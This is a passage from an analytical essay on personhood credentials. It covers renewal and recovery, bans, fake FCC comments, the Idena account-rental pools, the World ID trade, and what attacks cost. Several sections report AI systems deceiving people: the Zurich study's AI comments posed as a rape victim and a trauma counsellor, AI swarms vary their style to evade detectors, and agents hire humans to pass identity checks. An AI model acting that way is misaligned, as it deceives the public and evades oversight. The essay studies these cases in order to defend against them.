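Adler and colleagues think giving credentials a short lifespan may limit the use of stolen or sold ones more easily than regular re-authentication, which is hard to do privately. In *Clear Human Web*, the issuer regularly replaces its signing key, and every token signed with the old key expires with it.

If renewing an expired credential changes its secret, a service can count the same person more than once. Suppose the three issuers renew credentials every month, with a new secret each time. If a forum never rechecked old accounts, one person could open three a month, or 36 a year. Over a year, the organiser would need only 278 people to open 10,000 accounts. To prevent this, either the secret must stay the same after renewal, or the forum must ask members for a fresh proof each month and close the accounts of those who can't provide one.

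A lost phone creates a similar problem. The holder wants the old secret back, because a new one would produce new pseudonyms, which services would not link to the holder's existing accounts. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend encrypted backups and direct transfers between phones. Backups generally work only between phones of the same type, such as from one Android phone to another, and a transfer requires the old phone to be working. Someone who replaces a lost or broken Android phone with an iPhone may therefore be unable to recover the secret.

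Making the secret easier to export would help that person, but it would also help anyone who could force a holder to reveal it. Whoever has the secret can compute the holder's pseudonym at every service, including for accounts opened years ago. Bernstein and colleagues describe a useful application, in which buyers of controlled chemicals use a different pseudonym with each seller so that the sellers can't work out a confidential formula. Each buyer gives their secret to a regulator, who can then add up all that buyer's purchases. A police officer who demanded the secret at a border could use it in the same way to identify the holder's political accounts.

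If the secret is gone, the issuer has to decide whether to give the person a new one. Suppose our forum member, whose pseudonym is 18, gets a new secret, 7. Their pseudonym becomes 2^7 = 128, which is 13 mod 23, so they appear to be a new member. An honest member would lose their old account, but a member who had just been banned could rejoin by claiming that their phone was stolen. A hundred people who did this every month could open 1,200 extra accounts in a year. Easy replacement therefore undermines both bans and the credential limit.

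Making credentials hard to replace also has drawbacks. Adler and colleagues note that thieves have less reason to steal a credential if its owner can cancel and replace it quickly, and they don't want a misplaced phone to lock anyone out of vital services. One compromise is to make the person wait until the old credential would have expired. If credentials expired monthly, the wait would be tolerable for most uses, and a cheat who falsely reported a lost phone couldn't get a new credential until the old one had stopped working. But the forum would still have to recheck accounts, or the ones opened with the old credential would remain.

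An issuer can cancel a stolen credential early only if it knows which one belonged to the victim, so an issuer that deliberately kept no such record can't do it. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, hardware tokens or security questions whose answers don't identify anyone, and encryption for whatever the issuer does store. They also accept that some issuers may prefer imperfect recovery in exchange for more privacy.

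If the issuer cancels a stolen key by taking it off its list, the thief can't make new proofs, but the forum can't tell which existing accounts were opened with that key. In the token design, the thief can keep spending stolen tokens until the issuer changes its signing key.

### Wrongful bans

Bans on today's internet are easy to evade, which weakens enforcement but gives people a remedy when moderators make mistakes. Someone banned from a forum over a misread joke can open another account. If the forum requires a credential and permanently refuses that person's pseudonym, the mistake may last for life. If a service banned 50,000 people a year this way and 2% of the bans were mistakes, it would permanently shut out 1,000 innocent people each year.

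Adler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger enforcement could also penalize people who broke a rule by accident, and they ask services to make their rules easy to find and understand. Clear rules would help prevent accidental violations, but they wouldn't stop moderators from getting the facts wrong. A banned person could still appeal anonymously, because their phone can prove that it controls the banned pseudonym, but the forum would have to read the appeal.

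If a thief uses someone's credential to post abuse, the forum bans the victim's pseudonym. The ban still applies if the victim recovers the same secret. A new secret would let the victim back in, but it would do the same for anyone else who claimed theft. The forum can't tell real victims from false ones by their pseudonyms, so it needs other evidence, such as a sudden change in how the account behaved.

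Unlinkability limits the damage from a wrongful ban, because a ban at the forum has no effect at the dating site. That protection disappears if several services agree to use one shared name. A company that owned several large platforms could do this to exclude a person from all of them at once and connect everything the person did there.

With three issuers, someone banned from the forum can also return twice using their other credentials, whether or not they deserved the ban. Expiring bans would limit the harm to innocent people more evenly, since not everyone can get three credentials. For example, the forum could hash the year along with its name, so that every ban lapsed by January. Persistent abusers would return then too, but with only one account per credential.

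## Which deceptions a credential stops and which it leaves

A service that uses credentials to count people could turn away everyone without one, but Adler and colleagues also suggest milder options, such as labelling credential holders' accounts or showing their posts to more people.

| What the forum does | What a holder gains | What a fake account without a credential can still do |
|---|---|---|
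| Requires a credential to join | Entry | Read whatever is public |
| Asks for one only for certain actions | A vote in polls, or a free trial | Post and reply |
| Labels holders' accounts | A mark beside their name | Everything, without the mark |
| Ranks by it | A higher place on the page | Post lower down |
| Lets users filter by it | Readers who hide everyone else | Reach readers who leave the filter off |

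Some services already ask for more proof before certain actions. X lets users rate Community Notes, the corrections that other users attach to posts, only if they have a phone number that no other rater has used. X says it requires this to keep out sockpuppets. A credential could serve the same purpose and would be harder to collect in bulk than phone numbers.

How much a personhood credential helps against a deception depends mainly on how many people the deceiver has to pose as. Faking a public outcry takes thousands of accounts, so a limit of one or three per person stops it, but impersonating a journalist takes only one account, which the limit allows.

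### Comments to the Federal Communications Commission

Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments that the FCC received on net neutrality in 2017 were fake. Adler and colleagues describe the fakes as bot-generated, but the New York Attorney General's investigation found that their origins were more mixed (summarised in Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments against them. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

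Requiring a credential would have stopped almost all of the 19-year-old's comments. If the FCC had accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one comment per credential, he or she could have sent three.

In the industry campaign, the group hired six companies to collect comments from real people by offering prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The companies instead copied names and addresses they already had, and one used data that somebody had stolen and posted online. The people existed, so checking the names against a list of real people would not have caught the fake comments. A personhood credential, which doesn't check names, would have required a different person to take part in each comment.

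The companies could still have done the job they were hired for. The campaign paid them about 50 cents per comment. If each person had needed a $5 gift card to comment, the same budget would have bought at most 840,000 comments, about a tenth as many. Some of those people would have cared more about the gift card than about net neutrality, but they would have known what was being submitted in their name.

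The FCC would also have had to choose its issuers carefully to deal with comments from abroad, because a credential open to anyone in the world doesn't show that the holder lives in the United States. It could have accepted every comment and reported separately how many came from credential holders, to avoid silencing people without credentials.

In an interview with Dizikes (2026), in *Q&A*, Deb Roy of MIT argues that somebody should be "answerable" for every text in public life, even if AI wrote it. That is stronger than what a credential provides, because the FCC would know that a person was behind each comment but couldn't find that person to ask what they meant.

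### Ghost students

Fraudsters enrol "ghost students" at American colleges under stolen or invented identities to collect financial aid. Until the money arrives, they have to log in to online classes, hand in homework and answer teachers for each student. AI can now do most of this, so one person can run far more ghost students.

*AI正在批量制造“幽灵”* (小金牙, 2026) reports that California's community colleges received about 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and confirmed 223,000 fake enrolments. Fake students filled some popular online classes and kept real ones out. The US Department of Education says tighter checks blocked more than $1 billion of student-aid fraud in 2025. Since April 2026, the federal aid system has screened every application as it arrives, and it has flagged about 300,000 earlier ones for another check. The House passed a No Aid for Ghost Students Act in June.

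A fraud ring needs many fake students, so a credential limit would hurt it. But the colleges would have to compute pseudonyms from one shared name. Otherwise, a single credential could enroll one fake student at every college in the state.

A credential proves too little for awarding the aid itself, because the government has to know who the applicant is, whether they qualify and what they have already received. That requires an identity check, which, if done well, already stops one person from posing as hundreds. The credential would be more useful earlier, when a college reserves a place in a class for somebody who has only filled in a form. The college could use it to block mass applications without collecting everybody's documents. Adler and colleagues caution that extra steps in applying for benefits tend to make eligible people miss out, which matters a good deal at colleges that exist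 to admit nearly everyone.

Stolen identities are harder to stop. If an issuer gives out credentials based on photographs of documents, a thief with a thousand stolen identities may be able to get a thousand credentials. A credential also wouldn't catch a real person who enrols once, has an AI system do the coursework and keeps the money.

### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious kind of fake crowd, the malicious AI swarm. Its AI-controlled accounts keep their own identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a common goal, adjust to people's reactions and need little supervision. The main fear is that a swarm will create a synthetic consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so a thousand apparently independent voices can be persuasive even if none has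 a good argument.

This is mostly a forecast. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. About 70% of the operation's content was seen by only 1% of users. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. That is plausible, but cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, also describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging.

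If swarms do become common, they are the deception that credentials are best suited to stop. Existing detectors look for accounts that behave alike, and a good swarm evades them by varying its style and timing. A credential limit works even when the fake accounts go undetected. If a platform counts only likes from credential holders, an operator with 5,000 convincing personas but three credentials can add only three likes.

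The other 4,997 personas could still post wherever the platform allows unverified accounts, and they could send a politician or a journalist thousands of abusive messages. To avoid seeing them, the victim would need a filter that hides accounts without credentials. Schroeder and colleagues recommend "verified-yet-anonymous posting", but they warn that proof of being human is "no panacea", partly because criminals can hijack verified accounts.

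### Real people posting from a script

An organiser with enough supporters doesn't need fake people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical campaign app that alerts 5,000 supporters to a debate about a tax bill. Each supporter opens the app and, with a couple of taps, posts a caption that AI has written in their own style. The topic is trending within minutes, and no two posts are the same.

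Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda". Some of their evidence about the companies comes from marketing material, which they treat as a record of what the companies say they can do. They also cite an investigation into LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each user to post from their own account. LogiVote's confirmed clients are in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

A credential would not stop this campaign, because all 5,000 posters are real people and each posts only once. A "verified person" mark beside every post would make the campaign look more spontaneous than it does now. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests that the most likely near-term threat is a similar hybrid, which combines the volume of AI-generated content with people's local knowledge and credibility.

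I hesitate to call all of it deception, and Kunst and colleagues give reasons not to. Somebody who holds a view but writes badly can use such a tool to be heard, and supporters of a cause have always coordinated. The 5,000 people were also willing to press the button, which nobody could say of the FCC comments. But readers are misled about whether these people reached their views and chose their words independently. Kunst and colleagues would therefore regulate the organisers, for instance by making coordination platforms register as political action committees, the American bodies that must disclose their political funding.

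### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments on 1,061 posts, or 478 after excluding those that users later deleted. The AI comments won a delta 18% of the time when another model had first guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other details from their history, and 17% without those guesses. Ordinary users won one 3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to humans, because the software drafted 16 replies to each post, published only the best, and skipped posts that required recent knowledge.

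The AI-generated posts also gave false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers say that no user suspected AI.

A credential probably would not have stopped the researchers from posting undisclosed AI text on the forum. They were real people who could have obtained credentials, and one of them reviewed every comment before it appeared. They posted on 1,061 threads in four months, or about nine comments a day, which a single account could manage. The forum already banned undisclosed AI text, and a credential would not have made that rule easier to enforce.

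A credential would have helped a little. Anyone can read an account's history, so the same account can't plausibly belong to a rape victim one day and a male trauma counsellor the next. A strict limit on accounts per person would therefore have forced the team to use fewer personas. A credential would also have made the bans last. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results, but a team that cared less about its reputation could have opened new accounts.

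### "Fake Caroline" and "Fake Linda"

In September 2026 the British science journalist Caroline Williams revealed that an impostor had been pitching stories in her name to editors at *Nature* and *Science*. The news section of *Science* published and paid for one of them (Cutts 2026, *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*). The impostor had also contacted sources Williams had worked with. Chernova (2026) writes in *Something is rotten in the state of Science Writing* that the fraud came to light because some of the pitches reached a *Nature* editor who knew Williams personally.

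Another impostor, "Fake Linda", used the name of the journalist Linda Geddes, who published an investigation in October. That month the Irish broadcaster Moncrieff (2026) described emails in his name that he had never sent, in *I’ve been emailing obscure academics seeking radio interviews. Except I haven’t*.

A credential would not have exposed the impostor, because it doesn't show who holds it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a service could at least ban an impersonator it had caught. If *Science* required a credential with every pitch, one fraudster couldn't pitch there as both Caroline and Linda. That could help, since Looi (2026), in *The age of impersonators and AI*, thinks Geddes's investigation suggests that only a few people, or even one, may be responsible. But the first pitch would still get through, and the fraudster could also pitch to *Nature* under an unrelated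 pseudonym.

An identity check would do better, but a passport shows only that the writer is named Caroline Williams, and other people may share that name. The editor wants to know whether this is the Caroline Williams who wrote the earlier articles. The surest way to find out is to contact the author of those articles through a channel the editor already knew or found independently, never through an address in the pitch.

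Looi, an editor, reports that colleagues are planning to do roughly this, with a second message over LinkedIn, WhatsApp or Signal. *Science* now reportedly requires a video call with every journalist. Some editors discussed asking callers to touch their face to expose an AI filter, but several people told Looi that the latest filters already defeat this.

A second channel works only for people the editor can already find. First-time writers have no earlier articles and perhaps no public profile, and Looi fears that editors are becoming less willing to take a chance on them. A credential would show the editor that five unknown writers were five different people, but not that any of them had done the reporting.

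### What a "verified human" mark does to readers

No published experiment seems to have tested how people treat accounts that carry a personhood credential. The nearest evidence is about accounts that merely look human and badges that mean something else.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) tested how Reddit users responded to awards, small tokens of appreciation for a post. When accounts that appeared human gave awards praising someone's moral reasoning, the recipient went on to contribute slightly more. Awards from accounts that were openly bots could reduce activity for a while. The experiment had nine conditions and the positive effects only just reached statistical significance, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, people care whether they are dealing with a person.

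*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which people trusted profiles less if they suspected AI had written them, even though humans had written them all. A credential mark might restore some of that trust, but it wouldn't show that a human wrote the profile, because a credential holder can paste in AI-written text as easily as anyone else.

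Readers may well trust a personhood mark too much. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students used AI-generated study materials that an expert had checked, and they treated the "verified" label as a substitute for checking the materials themselves. The paper warns that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory. A personhood mark has the same weakness, because another person or a program may have started using the account years after the issuer saw the holder.

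A ranking rule that favours accounts with a credential will promote them however they behave. *In Bad Faith* (2026) examined replies on X to popular posts by news organisations and government accounts. Replies from verified accounts appeared on average in about 33rd place, compared with 60th for the rest. The study classed 81% of the verified accounts' interactions as bad faith, compared with 68% overall. X sells its badge, and people who pay for attention may be unusually quarrelsome, so a free credential might attract better-behaved users. *Retweets, Receipts, and Resistance* (2025) found that Twitter users shared verified accounts' messages about a public health crisis at a higher rate, and that some of those accounts relied on low-credibility sources. However, verified accounts often belonged to prominent people, whose messages others would have shared anyway.

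Adler and colleagues worry that readers will discount what people without credentials write, or even dismiss it as disinformation. This problem gets worse as credentials spread. Suppose a forum has 10,000 real members and 2,000 fake accounts, none of which has a credential. If 60% of the real members verify, a third of the unverified accounts are fake. If 90% verify, two-thirds are. Readers who distrust unverified accounts are then usually right, but the remaining 1,000 real members, who may include refugees and people with good reasons to avoid every issuer, will look as if they are probably fake too. Schroeder and colleagues expect something similar if AI text fills social media, with readers relying on badges and famous names and paying less attention to ordinary people.

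I take the worry seriously on both sides, though the evidence is indirect. Much of the harm comes from putting a mark beside somebody's name, which a service doesn't have to do. The forum could use credentials only for counting, showing that 312 different people liked a post without revealing which members are verified. Fake accounts would then add nothing to the count, and no individual's words would gain or lose credit. A dating site has a better reason to show a mark, because its users want to know whether a stranger exists. Even there, "one account per person" would be more accurate than "verified human".

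## Selling, renting and stealing credentials

A valid proof shows that an issuer once enrolled somebody and that whoever is online now can use that person's secret, but not that the two are the same person. A forum that receives a pseudonym can't tell whether it comes from the person who enrolled, someone who paid them, or someone who took their phone.

In a sale, the holder hands over the secret once and has no further involvement. In a rental, the holder stays involved, by producing proofs on request or by attending each renewal while somebody else runs the account. *Clear Human Web* lists this "renter" among the adversaries a design has to face. Under coercion, the holder is forced to give up the secret and may be unable to complain safely. A theft victim who notices the theft will report it, but a seller will make a report only if they can gain by cheating the buyer. Several defences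 try to make such cheating worthwhile.

### How Idena's members became puppets

The best-documented case is Idena, the cryptocurrency whose members prove they are human by solving picture puzzles at the same time. In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) traced its history from August 2019 to May 2022, largely through its public transaction record. Their account is unflattering, even though Nikulin is a founder of Idena and both he and Berman hold its tokens.

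Every one to three weeks, at a fixed hour, all members had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of photographs that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Members made the puzzles from pairs of random words. A newcomer reached full status after passing four sessions. A few quick people might manage two accounts, or very rarely three, but nobody could manage a hundred. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots did not succeed in creating fake accounts during those years, which ended well before today's models.

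Idena also discouraged account sales by giving sellers a reason to cheat buyers. Members earned tokens for passing the test and for running a computer that helped maintain the ledger, and the system locked 20% of those earnings. An owner could withdraw the locked tokens at any time, but doing so removed the account's verified status. A seller still knew the account's key after the sale, so they could take the buyer's money, withdraw the locked tokens and leave the buyer with an unverified account. The longer an account had been earning, the more its seller could gain this way. Even if the seller was honest, the buyer still needed someone to pass the next test.

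This discouraged sales, but people found a way to rent accounts instead. As the network grew past 6,000 accounts, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address at the same time, which suggested that one program held all their keys. Modified copies of the Idena software let people take the test without seeing their own key. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who received local currency for taking the test or finding others to take it.

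Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers. The median reward was $14 for a session of about fifteen minutes. At the median wages the paper estimates, that much work cost about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. An operator who paid those wages would have kept nearly all of the median reward and made a profit even on the lowest, $1.60. How much the operators actually paid is mostly unknown. One in Egypt shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

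The Idena team added warnings to the test pages, but few people left their operators. Some may not have been able to read the warnings, and others may not have cared. Operators could also easily replace anyone who left.

In March 2021, Idena decided to let pools operate openly. Members could now assign their accounts to a pool without revealing their keys, and each pool got one vote however many accounts it had. Pools also became cheaper to run, because they needed only one computer instead of one per account. Suppose each account earns *c* for the test and *m* for helping to maintain the ledger, the time spent on the test is worth *t*, and running a computer costs *n*. A pool of *a* accounts used to make *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*). Under the new rules it made *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*, so a pool of 1,000 accounts saved the cost of running 999 computers. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools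 of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while people on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts assigned to them. All 31 showed signs that the operator held the members' keys, although members no longer had to give them up. Some pools passed money to one another, so the 31 pools amounted to 23 separate entities. By May 2022, those 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

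The transfers are good evidence of who held the keys, but not of what the members understood. Some may have knowingly let an operator manage their accounts for a fee. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this was common, because they found no operator advertising such a service and no member complaining about one. They are relying on missing evidence, but if such arrangements were common, one would expect at least a few disputes among thousands of accounts.

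The one-vote rule limited the damage. In May 2022, people on their own held 27% of the accounts but about 89% of the votes, and they were able to change the reward system.

Idena paid people for being verified, so an operator could profit without any other use for the accounts. A credential from a tax office would pay nothing, so it would be worth renting only if somebody wanted to use it. But Idena's public ledger also made the pools much easier to find. Unlinkable credentials leave no such record, so a thousand rented credentials would look like a thousand ordinary members on a forum.

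### Trade in World IDs

In May 2023, The Block cited a report by the Chinese news site BlockBeats that people in China, where Worldcoin (now World) had not opened registration, were buying iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. A Worldcoin spokesperson acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which someone received an incentive to sign up for a World ID that then went to another person's app. According to Gizmodo, the company said that people were trading the verified IDs, not the scans.

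On that account, the iris scan could have worked correctly in every case, because each person scanned had a real eye that was new to the database. The credential then ended up with somebody else. A few hundred cases among the 1.7 million people then enrolled is far below one in a thousand, but the company could count only the cases it noticed.

EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT thinks a black market in verified accounts has weakened World's original purpose. A group in Berlin also reportedly swindled the company out of almost $700,000 worth of the tokens it gives people for enrolling, according to Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto*.

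Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude from comparing the two projects that a visible trade in accounts may mean that a system has not yet made accounts hard to sell, and that rental will follow once it does. In Idena, puppeteering spread after the designers had added such protections.

### Software that hires people

The proposal assumed that an AI can't turn up at the DMV in person. It still can't, but it can now easily hire a person to go. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can offer people paid tasks, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

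Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 offers that were public on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. The marketplace records how each poster connected, and 99 offers (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels and a program can operate the ordinary website, so this figure isn't the share posted by autonomous AI. But some accounts did behave like programs. The busiest one on the channel for AI agents posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart. Another asked workers to submit results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, which makes sense if a program is collecting them but not if a person is.

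Two researchers independently classified the offers. Eight involved credential or account fraud, including Gmail and Google Voice accounts at $12 to $15 each and verified accounts on a financial platform at $150. Five offered $3 to $5 for registering with cryptocurrency or financial platforms, including the identity check. Another offered $60 an hour for attending job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's professional profile. The median price was $13 for credential and account fraud and $25 across all offers, including harmless ones.

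These are advertised prices, and few deals went through. The offers had room for 12,049 workers, and posters had filled 0.8% of those places by one of the study's counts and 2.4% by another. More than half the offers dated from the launch week, when many people were probably just trying the site out. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 51 abusive offers and only one harmless one, so a marketplace could use such rules to remove the crudest offers.

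*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study of 779 listings on the site, found that 48.5% required the worker to do something in the physical world. Of the listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots, 75% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those from accounts labelled as human. Almost a third of all listings required proof of identity, which a dishonest poster could use for identity theft.

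Mehta and Deshkumar do not describe any offer for a personhood credential, but the registrations that include an identity check are similar. If an agent can pay people to pass an identity check, it can presumably pay them to enrol with an issuer. Each person could still get only one credential from each issuer, so 1,000 credentials from one issuer would take 1,000 people. Requiring people to enrol in person therefore makes an attack more expensive, but it doesn't stop AI agents from getting credentials.

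### When an attack pays

Buying identities is profitable as long as each one brings in more than it costs. The table shows what 10,000 identities would cost at reported prices, with solved CAPTCHAs for comparison.

| What the attacker buys | Reported price | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHAs, 2010 | $1 per thousand | $10 |
| Solved CAPTCHAs, 2026 | $0.10 to $5 per thousand | $1 to $50 |
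| Registrations with an identity check, 2026 | $3 to $5 | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| Gmail and Google Voice accounts, 2026 | $12 to $15 | $120,000 to $150,000 |
| The median task on RentAHuman.ai, 2026 | $25 | $250,000 |
| World IDs, 2023 | from $30 | from $300,000 |
| Verified financial accounts, 2026 | $150 | $1.5 million |

At $25 each, 10,000 identities would cost 25,000 times as much as the same number of CAPTCHAs at the 2010 price. This comparison is only illustrative, because the $25 is what posters offered for all kinds of odd jobs, and nobody has shown that 10,000 people would sell a credential for that amount.

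The comparison also makes credentials look more protective than they are, because a solved CAPTCHA works once, while a bought credential can open an account at every service that accepts it. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this kind of sharing. If a resource costs K and supports m accounts, each with an added cost c, the cost per account is K/m + c. By its calculation, assuming that each account needs its own phone number overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A $25 credential used at ten services would cost $2.50 per account, plus the cost of running each one. Within a single service, m stays at one because each credential is limited to one account, so sharing doesn't help someone rig one forum's poll.

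The cost of an attack also depends on how often the attacker must buy new credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) compares resources that an attacker can buy once and reuse with resources that nobody can transfer or carry over to the next period. Maintaining a crowd of fake participants for longer costs little extra with reusable resources, but with the other kind, the cost rises in proportion to both the size of the crowd and the time. If credentials never expired, 10,000 bought at $25 each would cost $250,000 however long the attacker used them. If the attacker had to pay the same price again every month, a year would cost $3 million.

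Idena shows why a recurring cost may not be enough to deter attackers. Its operators needed people's time for every session, but each session also brought in new rewards. Renewals deter only attackers who earn less from an identity in each period than they pay to rent it.

The price would also change as the attacker bought more. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring a system by what an attacker pays for the second, third and nth key, with the ideal being a free first key and infinitely expensive later ones. The first few hundred sellers may accept $30, but the ten-thousandth may want much more. Unlike a fake account, each seller could also talk to a journalist.

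At these prices, credentials would make many current abuses unprofitable. A spammer would lose money paying $25 for an account that the service will soon ban. The broadband industry group that spent $4.2 million on comments to the Federal Communications Commission would have needed over $212 million to buy an identity for each of its 8.5 million comments.

Other attacks could easily be worth the expense. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) modelled organisations in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on how the organisation is run. One voting rule gives small holdings more votes per token, to limit the power of the rich. They calculate that under this rule, an attacker who split tokens among many wallets could spend about $75,000 to win a vote on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, with $300 million at stake. Requiring a personhood credential for each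 wallet would stop one person from posing as thousands. But if 10,000 voters were enough to win, hiring them at $25 each would cost less than 0.1% of the amount at stake.

### Theft and coercion

A thief may not need the holder's phone if the issuer is careless about replacing lost credentials. *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* (Torpey, 2026) describes a similar failure at a prediction market. When somebody tried to open a new account with an existing customer's details, such as a stolen Social Security number, the system reportedly let them into that customer's account. The bug affected nearly 500 people. An issuer that replaced credentials for anyone who knew the holder's details would have the same problem, and those details are easy to find. Torpey, writing in September 2026, notes that 153 million driving licences had gone on sale a few weeks earlier,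 after a breach at an identity-verification company.

Coercion is harder to deal with because the victim may cooperate at every step. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* argues that taking part online should be an inalienable right that people keep even if someone robs or threatens them. A system can restore access by letting holders cancel a credential and get a new one once they are safe. This also discourages sales, because the seller could cancel the credential the next day. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, World had promised such replacements but, as far as they knew, had not introduced them by December 2023.

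Replacing a credential does little to protect a holder whom somebody else still controls. An employer who has confiscated workers' credentials can take the workers back to the issuer as a group to get new ones. Easy replacement would also let banned users return.

### Making credentials harder to pass on

Expiry dates are the simplest defence, because they force a buyer to keep paying the original holder. However, they reduce privacy by making the holder deal with the issuer more often. If renewal requires a new scan or document check, the issuer handles sensitive data again each time. Monthly renewal also gives the issuer twelve records a year showing that the person is still active.

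A face check can test whether the original holder is present. World has proposed a method that compares the user's face with their enrolment picture on their phone, so the picture doesn't have to leave the device. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has since introduced tools for banks that combine its credentials with liveness checks.

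This would stop a buyer who has only the secret, unless the buyer can fake the face. World concedes in its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, that a phone might not run the right program or receive genuine camera images. A paid holder could also pass the check with their own face. But frequent checks would make rental much less convenient, because an operator with 500 accounts would need 500 people on call. They would also intrude on everyone else. A member of a support group for abuse victims might reasonably refuse to turn on a camera before posting, even if the picture never left the phone.

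Tying the credential to a phone's security chip avoids using the camera. *Anonymous age verification* (Levine, 2026) argues that this makes age credentials "a lot harder" to pass on without preventing it, much as security features do for passports. A buyer would need the phone itself or its owner's continuing help. The holder gives up little privacy to services if the proof hides the phone's key. However, the holder depends on phone makers and may lose the credential if they lose the phone.

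Tokens can also carry restrictions. *Anonymous credentials* describes tokens that a user ties to one website and one date, without the issuer seeing either. A buyer can't stockpile these tokens or use them on other websites, though a seller could still make them for the site and date a buyer requests. If people have to request a token just before each visit, the timing of the request could help link them to that visit.

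### Tokens that punish the seller

*Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and colleagues, 2024) proposes making tokens unusable without a valuable secret belonging to the holder, such as the key to the holder's savings. Anyone selling a token would then have to trust the buyer with those savings.

Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, found that a seller can get around this by keeping the secret and helping the buyer each time the buyer wants to use a token. To deter this, their design lets the buyer steal the secret during that help without the seller noticing, so renting out a credential becomes as risky as handing over the secret.

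That should deter a person with savings from dealing with strangers. It wouldn't deter someone with nothing to lose, and the people who sold World IDs for $30 probably had little. The operator of a pool like those on Idena might also set up the accounts and supply the secrets, so neither side would have anything to steal. The tokens can stay anonymous, but Durak and colleagues describe trade-offs between anonymity and preventing transfers. Holders would also have to risk something valuable to join a forum, and a criminal who forced them to help could take that too.

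Another approach exposes people who use a token too often. It can build on the proof described earlier, in which the phone answers a challenge c with z = k + c · x, where x is the holder's secret and k is a random number that hides it. Suppose the system makes the phone use the same k whenever it spends the same token. If k is 4 and x is 6, a challenge of 2 produces the answer 16, which reveals nothing about x on its own. If the holder spends the token again and the challenge is 5, the answer is 34. Anyone with both answers can then find the holder's secret by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges, which gives (34 − 16) / (5 − 2) = 6.

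*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) describes tokens with a limited number of uses and a way to trace anyone who exceeds the limit. In the basic version, the issuer can connect each use to the person who obtained the token. A variant removes that link, but then holders can't delegate their tokens. Both versions catch only people who exceed the limit, so they would expose somebody who sold one token to a hundred buyers, but not somebody who rented out only their own allowance. An honest user whose phone accidentally spent a token twice could also lose their anonymity.

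Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors*, attaching the user's encrypted identity to every proof. If somebody detects misuse, such as a person selling proofs of age online, investigators can have the identity decrypted through a legal process involving law enforcement, a judicial body and an independent privacy organisation. If the first two conspired, the privacy organisation could detect it and block further use. In prototype tests, the scheme added only 13–16% to user-side computation.

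This is the only one of these measures designed to identify a renter who stays within every limit. But somebody has to notice the misuse first, and unlinkable proofs provide little evidence of it. The measure also conflicts with the unlinkability that the 2024 definition requires. Anonymity would depend on three institutions continuing to behave well and on nobody stealing their keys. The identity revealed would also be the enrolled person's. In a pool like Idena's, that may be someone earning 18 cents a session rather than the operator who hired them.

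## AI agents that act for a person

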